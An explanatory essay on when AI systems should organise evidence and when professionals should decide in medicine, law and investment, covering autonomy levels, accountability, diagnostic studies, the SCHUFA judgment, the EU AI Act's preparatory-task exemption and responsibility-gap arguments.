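# When AI should organise evidence and when it should decide in investment, medicine and law

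## What is the difference between organising evidence and being accountable for a decision?

Professional work in medicine, law and investment involves organising evidence and making decisions, and different people often do each. Organising evidence means finding, selecting, summarising and arranging the material that someone else will use to decide. An accountable decision-maker is the person or firm that has authority to decide, must give reasons for the decision, and can face sanctions or financial liability for it. For example, a nurse takes a patient's history, a paralegal finds judgments or an analyst builds a spreadsheet, and then a physician, lawyer or portfolio manager makes the decision and is accountable for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language), now do a growing share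 of the organising, and many of them can produce a conclusion as easily as a summary.

A patient with joint pain may have a medical record of several hundred pages. An AI system condenses it to one page of current drugs, allergies, test results and past diagnoses. The physician reads the page, examines the patient and writes a prescription. In a law office, a system searches a database for judgments on late delivery under a sales contract and returns eight, with a paragraph on each. The lawyer files a brief that relies on three of them. At an investment firm, a system reads five years of a company's accounts and flags that profits have risen while cash from customers has not. The portfolio manager sells the shares.

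In each case software organised the evidence and a person decided. Fairly small changes to the software would alter that. It could end the one-page summary with a proposed drug and dose, turn the eight judgments into a finished brief, or trigger the sale when it warned about cash.

### A ladder of roles

The possible roles of a system form a ladder, on which each step up leaves less for the professional to do.

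| Role of the system | Medicine | Law | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds old kidney tests in the record | Finds judgments on late delivery | Finds the cash-flow statements |
| Summarise | Condenses the record to a page | States what each court held | Describes the trend in profit and cash |
| Rank | Orders possible diagnoses by likelihood | Orders judgments by their value to the client | Orders shares by expected return |
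| Recommend one option | Proposes one drug and dose for this patient | Proposes one argument for this brief | Proposes that this client sell |
| Decide subject to a veto | Issues the prescription unless a physician stops it | Files the brief unless a lawyer stops it | Places the order unless a manager stops it |
| Decide and act | Issues the prescription | Files the brief | Places the order |

Retrieving and summarising evidence are plainly ways of organising it. Ranking can also amount to a recommendation, which is an output that favours one or more courses of action for a particular person or case. A list of court judgments in order of relevance is organised evidence, but a list of drugs in order of suitability for a named patient is a recommendation because it favours the drug at the top. The largest change comes when the person holds only a veto. A recommendation has no effect until a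 person acts on it, but a decision subject to veto takes effect unless someone intervenes, so a busy professional who does nothing has in practice agreed to it.

Engineers drew up scales of this kind long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Recent scales for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) may define each level by the AI's role or by the user's. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one scale of each type. The first gives the AI roles such as consultant or collaborator. The second, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), gives the user roles that run from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails,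 reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop.

A single product can automate some parts of a job more than others. *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson* (Lagioia and Contissa, 2020) scores IBM's Watson, an early example of AI-based clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment), on four separate functions, with zero meaning fully manual work. Watson scored five out of five for both acquiring and analysing information. It drew on health records, medical literature and trial reports, filtered them and compared the results. It scored two out of six for selecting a decision, because it offered a ranked list of diagnoses with confidence scores and left the physician free to choose another. It scored zero out of eight for carrying out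 treatment.

Watson's profile shows that a system can automate nearly all the work of handling evidence and still leave the decision to a human. But the designers fixed the criteria for filtering evidence in advance, and physicians could not see them, so physicians chose freely only among what the filter let through. Such filtering can sometimes determine a decision before anyone knowingly makes it.

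### The parts of accountability

A narrower definition of "accountable" is more useful here than the everyday one, which often means little more than trustworthy or open. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not be the actor's employer or client, and Bovens gives courts and professional associations as examples of forums that never delegated the task. The possibility of consequences is essential, even if nobody imposes them, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Publishing data is not enough either, because no particular forum has to examine it.

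The regulated professions add two conditions that apply before anything has gone wrong, which gives four parts in all:

- **Authority to decide.** A patient consents to treatment, a client instructs a lawyer, an investor signs a mandate, and the law allows the professional to act on it.
- **Competence that someone has checked.** Examiners, supervisors and regulators test the professional or inspect the firm.
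- **A duty to give reasons.** The professional must be able to explain the decision to the person it affects and, if challenged, to a court or a disciplinary body.
- **Exposure to sanction and compensation.** The professional can lose the right to practise, pay a fine or owe damages.

A very accurate AI system meets at most one of the conditions for being accountable for a decision, which is that someone has checked its competence. Suppose researchers have found that a system diagnoses better than the physician who uses it. They have checked its competence only loosely, because a benchmark is a narrower test than medical training and no licensing board set it. Accuracy also gives the system no authority. A pharmacist, for example, cannot ordinarily dispense a prescription drug just because a program named it. The system can generate an explanation on request, but it has no duty to give one,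 and the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. If its error injures a patient, it has no licence to lose and no assets from which to pay compensation.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same definition to AI and concludes that people too often cannot question today's systems or discuss their actions with them, let alone sanction them. Developers can correct a model after it fails, which no one can reliably do with a surgeon who resists correction. Kun treats such updates to the AI as the purpose of holding anyone to account. But the developer is the one who responds to the threat of a sanction, by changing the model.

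Better models will not by themselves make AI accountable for decisions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that accountability is relational, so an agent cannot have it in isolation. A legislature could in principle create such relations for an AI system, though philosophers disagree about whether the result would count as accountability. For now, people and companies are held accountable.

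### Licence, care and loyalty

A licence is permission from the state or a professional body to do reserved work, such as prescribing certain drugs or representing another person in court. Whoever grants it can withdraw it. Doing reserved work without a licence is unauthorised practice, even when the work is good. In investment, a firm's registration with a regulator serves a similar purpose.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Courts judge it against the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same position. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English version. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical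 and defensible basis, so a practice can be negligent even if the whole profession follows it. The patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor fell below the standard and that this caused the injury.

Negligence concerns whether a choice was reasonable, so a doctor who misses a rare disease after a sensible examination has made an error without being negligent. For the same reason, a doctor who overrules an AI system is not automatically in breach of duty because the system performs better on average. Berz argues that the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and that a doctor has a duty to use or follow an AI tool only where an institution has validated it and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would come to require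 machines in some areas of diagnosis once they were demonstrably superior. The two views overlap, because Berz accepts that English courts have sometimes found it indefensible to leave available diagnostic technology unused. Better AI can raise the standard of care, but the physician remains responsible for meeting it.

Fiduciary duty is a duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. US investment advisers owe it to their clients, and lawyers owe a similar duty to theirs. The duty of loyalty goes beyond negligence law, so an adviser who recommends a fund to earn an undisclosed commission breaches it even if the fund does well. A similar worry about an AI system is whose interest its designers built it to serve, which accuracy scores do not measure.

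### The act that marks ownership

In each field, someone takes responsibility for a decision through a specific act. In medicine, a clinician writes a prescription or order, which a pharmacist or nurse then relies on. In litigation, a lawyer signs a filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a court can impose sanctions if the lawyer has not. In investment, an adviser may make a recommendation, which the client accepts or refuses, or place a discretionary trade, which the client has authorised in advance by letting the adviser buy and sell without asking each time. When the adviser only makes a recommendation, the client takes the final step, but the adviser is still accountable for the advice.

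A court or regulator can use these acts to identify whom to question. The acts are weak evidence that the person thought about the matter, since a signature takes a second and software can now prepare everything that comes before it. Berz warns that effective decision-making authority may pass from clinicians to opaque systems shaped by commercial incentives, and the prescription would not show it. *Towards Accountability* describes a similar problem in public offices that use software built around its designer's priorities. If citizens can get an answer from the official but not from the developer, answerability is only formal.

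Taking responsibility for a decision means little without independent review, in which a professional checks the grounds for an AI output instead of approving it on trust. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated suggestions too readily and to miss what the system did not flag, makes such review harder. In the three opening cases, missing what was not flagged is the more awkward problem, because a lawyer who reads eight summaries with care may still never learn of a ninth judgment that goes the other way. AI can help and harm at the same time, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Designers of AI agents face the same difficulty, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists meaningless approvals as an open problem for systems in which the user's only role is to approve.

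### What the systems can do in 2026

The division of work between software that organises evidence and professionals who decide was easier to defend when the software was clearly worse at reaching conclusions. Software is no longer clearly worse at diagnosis, at least on written cases.

The largest recent comparison appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request information and argue over the results. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the researchers turned 304 difficult published cases and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises, in which doctors and MAI-DxO started with a little information and had to ask for more. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of the difficult cases and 80.3% of the emergency ones, compared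 with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist physicians. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the system performed best when running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figure of 36% makes MAI-DxO look somewhat better than it should, because hospitals normally send cases that difficult to specialists or teams, and the study compared the system with generalists working alone. The emergency cases were more typical, so the gap there is more informative. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system while physicians assess them independently, but has given no start date.

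An earlier *Science* study, from April 2026, used records of real emergency patients at the same hospital. OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Other tests cover what the doctor should do next. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on about 150 primary care cases, using a 100-point scale it describes as exploratory. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2, Gemini 62.9, GPT 73.2 and Opus 86.6. The gap among the AI systems was as wide as the gap between most of them and the physicians, so a claim about what AI can do means little unless it names the model.

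Some results favour doctors over AI in making the final decision. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* tested DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 on ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The models did very well at summarising the case and listing the diseases to consider, but physicians were significantly better at naming the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in its list without ranking it first. These results fit an arrangement in which AI ranks the possible diagnoses and a doctor chooses among them, though the study covered only one condition and newer models have since overtaken those it tested.

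*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to all tests that give physicians a written account prepared by other clinicians, because language models are strongest at working with text. The paper goes too far in calling the conclusions scientifically invalid, since reading a record and reasoning from it is a real part of a physician's job and the models do it well. But it is right that these tests leave out the earlier work of examining the patient and deciding what to write down.

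Much of MAI-DxO's gain came from the general-purpose models it runs on, and law offices and investment firms can use similar models to search judgments, draft briefs, read accounts and propose trades. Accuracy is harder to score in law and investment than in medicine. A diagnosis can be checked against the one in the record, but a sensible trade may lose money, and two competent lawyers may argue the same appeal on different grounds. Courts and regulators in those fields therefore have more reason to examine how the decision-maker reached the decision, since accuracy rankings are less likely to settle the matter.

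## When does organising the evidence amount to making the decision?

An AI system that organises evidence has in effect made the decision when an equally truthful arrangement of the same evidence would have led to a different choice, and the decision-maker had no realistic way to notice. Even a system that only retrieves and summarises can determine the decision, most easily by leaving something out, because readers cannot see what is missing.

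### What a summary leaves out

Suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease, and physicians treat it once its probability passes 50%. One patient's record contains three relevant findings, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 0.3. A likelihood ratio is how many times as often a finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it, so the first two findings make the disease more likely and the third, perhaps a normal blood test, makes it less likely.

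To combine them, a physician turns the 10% into odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by each ratio. (This assumes the findings are independent among people with the disease, and among people without it.) All three findings give 1/9 × 4 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is a probability of about 29%. If the summary omits the third finding, the odds are 1/9 × 4 × 3 = 1.33, which is a probability of about 57%. The physician now treats the patient, although every sentence in the summary is true.

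| Likelihood ratios of the findings in the summary | Probability of disease | Does the physician treat? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 0.3 | 29% | No |
| 4 and 3 | 57% | Yes |
| 4 and 0.3 | 12% | No |
| 3 and 0.3 | 9% | No |

Only one of the three possible omissions changes the treatment, but a test that counted missing facts would give all three faulty summaries the same score. The omitted finding doesn't have to be strong evidence, because any ratio below 0.75 would have kept the probability under 50%. A summariser can therefore reverse a decision by dropping weak or normal results to save space, even though this looks like sensible editing.

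The physician wanted a summary because the record was too long to read, so the organiser has to leave some findings out. A finding matters if it could move the decision across the threshold. To select well, the organiser must have some idea of what the decision is and how close it is to the threshold, so good summarising already involves part of the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis.

### Order, wording, defaults and time

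The order of a list can influence its reader even when the list is complete. A list of possible causes of a patient's chest pain may begin with a strained muscle if sorted by likelihood, but begins with a heart attack if sorted by danger, and both lists can be accurate. A lawyer who sorts judgments by how often later courts have cited them will see the old authorities first, and may never reach last year's judgment that narrowed them.

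Wording matters most when the evidence is close to a threshold. One system could describe a 29% probability as "unlikely" and another as "nearly one in three". A figure given without its range can also mislead. If studies put the third finding's ratio anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of disease lies between about 21% and 52%. That range crosses the treatment threshold, but a reader given only the 29% figure would not know this.

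Defaults influence people who act as well as those who fail to use a veto. A prescription screen may open with one drug and a standard dose filled in. The physician still signs, but choosing anything else takes extra work and perhaps a written reason. The person who set the default has provisionally chosen the treatment for every patient whose physician has no strong view.

Time determines whether anyone can correct the other four. At a minute a page, a 300-page record takes five hours to read. If a clinic uses AI summaries to raise a physician's list from 12 patients to 20 in an eight-hour day, the time for each patient falls from 40 minutes to 24, and the physician loses the minutes that might have been used to check the record. By scheduling this way, the clinic's managers, more than the software, have turned the summary into the decision.

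### The SCHUFA judgment

European courts have faced this problem in credit scoring. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled that this right can apply even if a bank employee reads a computed score before refusing a loan, and so appears to have made the decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

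SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely a person is to repay. It bases this prediction on how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order anything further, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

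The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's application when the score is too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If scoring were only a preparatory act, OQ could not get an explanation of the logic behind the score from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank might owe her one but would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

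The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid authorisation, as Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the kind of secrecy OQ had met. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the agency had used and how, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling strengthened the right to an explanation for people in OQ's position, but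 it did not settle how heavily a recipient must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

That threshold is hard to apply because a high rate of agreement does not prove dependence. A physician who checks every suggestion against the record and accepts 98% of them has the same agreement rate as one who accepts 98% without reading them. Their decisions differ only when the system is wrong, so researchers studying over-reliance plant errors to see whether professionals find them.

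It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to medicine, law and investment. A hospital whose physicians nearly always acted on an outside company's risk score would be in much the same position as SCHUFA's customers. It would also face stricter rules, because health data are a special category under the GDPR, and automated decisions may use them only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The judgment would apply less clearly to a hospital that ran its own software, because the CJEU stressed the gap that arises when three parties are involved, and here the patient could ask the hospital directly. A ranking of company shares falls outside Article 22 because it does not evaluate a person. The judgment also concerned a number, so a one-page summary without a score would be a harder case, even though the omission example suggests that a summary can matter just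 as much.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act tries to identify in advance the organising work that is safe to leave lightly regulated. It imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those meant for any of the uses listed in its Annex III, in eight areas such as employment, credit and the administration of justice. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four kinds of task, any one of which is enough:

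- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a finished draft;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

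The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or economic situation. Credit scores like SCHUFA's are profiling, so a credit agency cannot avoid the Act's requirements by calling them preparatory either.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. A program that files visa papers in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can qualify, but not if it ranks the papers by merit, hides some of them or labels them "useful" and "less useful". A system that lists the relevant legal provisions for officials assessing benefit claims can count as preparatory, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot. Requiring a human to approve the output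 is not enough for a provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to gain the exemption. If a provider splits one product into several modules that each look harmless, regulators would assess them together when their joint output materially influences a decision.

The draft's treatment of hiding and ranking fits the omission example well, but its treatment of search is less convincing. For tools that judges use, the Commission generally places advanced search outside the high-risk class but includes tools that select precedents by analysing the facts of the case, even if they never propose a judgment. Yet a keyword search also puts its results in some order, and a judge may stop reading before reaching the one that matters. A line between retrieving and interpreting is easier to apply than one based on influence, but it overlooks some influence.

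The Article 6(3) exemption will directly affect only a small part of the work in the three fields. Annex III covers tools for judges but not for lawyers, and it covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. AI in medical devices can also be classed as high-risk under EU product safety law, and the exemption does not apply in that case. The US has a different test for clinical software, which depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation.

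The exemption and the duties it lifts do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 6(3). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. The rules will not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect unless the design of those systems changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

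Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, but the 2026 regulation reduced what the public entry must contain. Under *Annex VIII*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it offers the system. The European Union defends the change as more proportionate, and national authorities can still request the full assessment. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), digital rights groups object that researchers and affected people will find it harder to check whether companies classify their systems correctly. The groups have the better argument on this point, because two providers could both claim a "preparatory task", one for an index and the other for a summary that drops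 normal test results, and their public entries would no longer have to explain the difference.

The AI Act and the SCHUFA judgment also differ in timing. Under the Act, a provider claims the exemption before the first sale, based on what it intends the system to do, while the CJEU looked at what recipients did with the score afterwards. If officials gradually came to follow a "preparatory" tool's output in nearly every case, the provider's classification could stand until a regulator re-examined it. Regulators will be able to re-examine classifications and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

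### Human juniors select evidence too

Junior doctors, law clerks and analysts have long shaped decisions by selecting the evidence their seniors see. A junior doctor who presents a patient to a consultant in two minutes leaves out most of the record, and a clerk's memo may determine which arguments a judge reads closely. Yet people still regard the consultant and the judge as the decision-makers, which suggests that selecting evidence is not enough to make someone the decision-maker.

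The objection is right that selecting evidence is normal and that a senior can remain accountable without reading everything. But seniors can rely on juniors because of what they know about them and can ask them to do, and not all of this applies to software.

Training is the weakest of the differences between a junior doctor and a model. Recent models beat many physicians on written cases, and a model may be more likely than a tired junior to recognise that a normal blood test matters. But the junior has usually seen the patient and can mention that something does not fit. The consultant also once did the junior's job and has a fair idea of what juniors miss. Few consultants know as much about what a model misses, and a model may write a fluent page after failing to read the scanned documents at the back of the file.

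Accountability is a clearer difference between human assistants and AI models. A consultant can ask a junior doctor why a case presentation left out a test, and the junior has a reputation and often a licence to protect. Many clerks and analysts hold no licence, so the judge or firm answers for their work, much as they would for software. But a clerk or analyst can still lose their job over a careless or slanted memo. A model has nothing comparable at stake when it explains an omission.

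A junior doctor who tends to leave out normal results affects the patients of one or two consultants. If a widely used AI system has the same habit, it in effect sets a rule for every hospital that has bought it, even though no medical body ever considered or adopted that rule.

Scale matters more when errors are correlated. Suppose two juniors each miss a key finding in 5% of cases, and their misses are unrelated. Both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases, so a second reader is a strong safeguard. If a hospital instead runs a model with the same 5% miss rate twice, or buys two products built on it, the second reading may miss nearly everything the first one missed, and both would then fail in close to 5% of cases. Juniors trained by the same teachers share blind spots too, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but their misses will usually overlap less than those of two copies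 of one model.

Correlated errors have one advantage. Because they recur, they are easier to find, and a developer can correct them everywhere at once. If a system omits a key finding in 5% of cases, a reviewer who compares 60 randomly chosen summaries with the full records has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one such omission. The reviewer must also ask whether each omission would have changed the decision, since only one of the three did in the worked example.

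## Can an AI system be accountable, or only the people and companies behind it?

Suppose an AI summary omits a patient's normal blood test, so the physician gives the patient an unnecessary drug that causes harm. The physician acted sensibly given the summary, and the developer could not have predicted that the system would omit that test for that patient. Some philosophers would say that nobody is to blame and call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame because a machine made the choice.

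At present only people and companies can be accountable for what an AI system does. The responsibility gap is a serious problem if accountability means moral blame, but a much smaller one if it means giving reasons, deterring carelessness or paying for harm, because companies can do all three.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
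2. Nobody who builds or uses a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

The premises about control and learning come from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results, unless the machine does not behave as the manual specifies, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

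Machine learning disrupts this arrangement. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find the faulty one. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that its makers cannot read directly, so they have to infer it from tests. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are a normal part of how they work.

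Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause them distress. Matthias argues that the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

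Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that blaming a machine makes sense only if people can punish it, which requires that it can suffer. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control what it later learned, and its commander did not choose the target. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because someone must be responsible for every death in a war.

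Sparrow doubts that leaving the final decision to a human settles who is responsible. If a pilot fires at a plane that an AI system has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. A physician who relies on an incorrect AI summary is in a similar position.

### Objections to the premises

People can be responsible for things they could not control at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is still responsible for the crash, having chosen to drink before driving. Some legal liability also requires much less control than moral blame does.

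The premise about learning requires too much foresight. If tests show that a system drops a key finding from 5% of its summaries, a hospital can expect about 50 faulty summaries in every 1,000, even though it cannot say which patients they will affect. Matthias considers this reply and rejects it because an error rate guarantees nothing about a particular case. He is right that nobody chose the particular error, but the hospital chose to use a system with that error rate and can be responsible for that choice. Matthias was also most concerned with machines that keep learning in use, whereas many language models stay fixed between releases, so a hospital can test the version it will use.

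Another objection is that those who deploy a system can accept responsibility for it in advance. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could take it on. Sparrow had already considered a military version, in which an officer accepts the risk of a stray robot much like that of a stray shell. He replied that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer. His reply applies less to a company that has tested a product, profits from it and could have declined to sell it, and more to salaried physicians whose hospital makes a tool compulsory and expects them to accept the risk.

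Some philosophers also dispute the premise that a machine cannot be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* answers Sparrow's claim that there would be nobody suitable to punish. His requirement that whoever is punished be able to suffer may also rule out companies, which courts fine and regulators close even though they cannot suffer. Sparrow's argument therefore better supports the claim that software cannot deserve moral blame than the claim that nobody can be accountable for it.

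### The moral crumple zone

People often fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here, a human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology instead of the person.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the plane. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning sounded again. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. The official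 report described several causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could be charged. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

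The human operators in these cases did make mistakes, and the safety driver may have been watching a television show. Elish argues that they received more of the blame than they had of the control. In the 1980s, by contrast, the manufacturer took the blame when the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had seen no sign that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software fault before the press reported it.

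The comparison suggests that people blame operators mainly when the operators visibly had a chance to intervene. A physician who signs an AI-drafted order had that chance, even if the clinic allowed too little time to review the order. But Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, so these cases do not show how a court would treat the physician.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out when it is fair to hold someone responsible for an autonomous system. They argue that a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

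Tracking means the system responds to the facts and human reasons that matter, so that it would act differently if they were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

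Suppose an AI system drafts an order for the standard dose of a painkiller that can harm weak kidneys, and a physician signs it. To check whether the draft depends on the patient's record, a hospital could change one item in a copy of the record and run the system again. The draft should change if the kidney test is worse, or if the patient has said they would rather bear some pain than risk side effects. If the system writes the standard dose whatever the record contains, the first order was right only by luck.

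Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. The developer may know the system cannot read scanned documents but assume physicians will check them. The physician may accept responsibility for the order but believe the system has read the whole record. Neither person meets both parts of the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such a split leaves a responsibility gap. The developer could close the gap by telling the physician that the system cannot read scans, provided the clinic allows the physician time to read them.

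The account does not specify how reliable tracking must be or whose reasons the system should follow. A system that served a hospital's wish to save money could count as being under meaningful human control, though the account does not treat control alone as enough to make a system good. Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so a safety manager at the hospital could satisfy it even if the physician who signs knows very little about the system. Many patients would reasonably want more than that.

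### Who can supply what accountability is for

Accountability is meant to provide at least four things: reasons for a decision, someone to blame, deterrence and compensation. These can come from different parties.

| | A company | An insurer | A software system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Yes, from its staff, tests and records | Only for its own prices and payments | It can generate an explanation, which may not match how it reached the answer |
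| Blame | Yes in law, though philosophers dispute whether a company can deserve moral blame | No, because it pays under a contract and did nothing wrong | No, if blame requires the ability to suffer |
| Deterrence | Yes, because fines and lawsuits cost it money | Indirectly, through premiums and conditions of cover | No, though its developer can change it |
| Compensation | Yes, while it has the money | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | No, because it owns nothing |

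Insurance can compensate injured patients while weakening a developer's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose an AI system drafts 100,000 medical orders a year, and one in 10,000 causes harm that costs $200,000 to compensate. The expected loss is $2 million a year, or $20 per order. If an insurer charges every developer a flat $20 per order, it can compensate all ten patients, but a developer that halves its errors saves nothing on premiums. That developer would save $1 million a year if premiums were based on each system's error rate.

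Insurers would need good data to set premiums in this way. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to estimate the losses an AI agent may cause, based on its observed behaviour, the setting in which it works and what its customers stand to lose. Insurers have little data on past losses of this kind, and one fault in a widely used model could produce many claims at once.

Andrew Lo, who directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, thinks AI advisers lack a deterrent. According to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, he told CNBC that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers, but has no fiduciary duty and cannot suffer for its mistakes as they can. Without personal liability, he said, the principle of putting the client first has "no teeth". A human adviser can lose a licence or a lawsuit and, in serious cases,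 face criminal charges.

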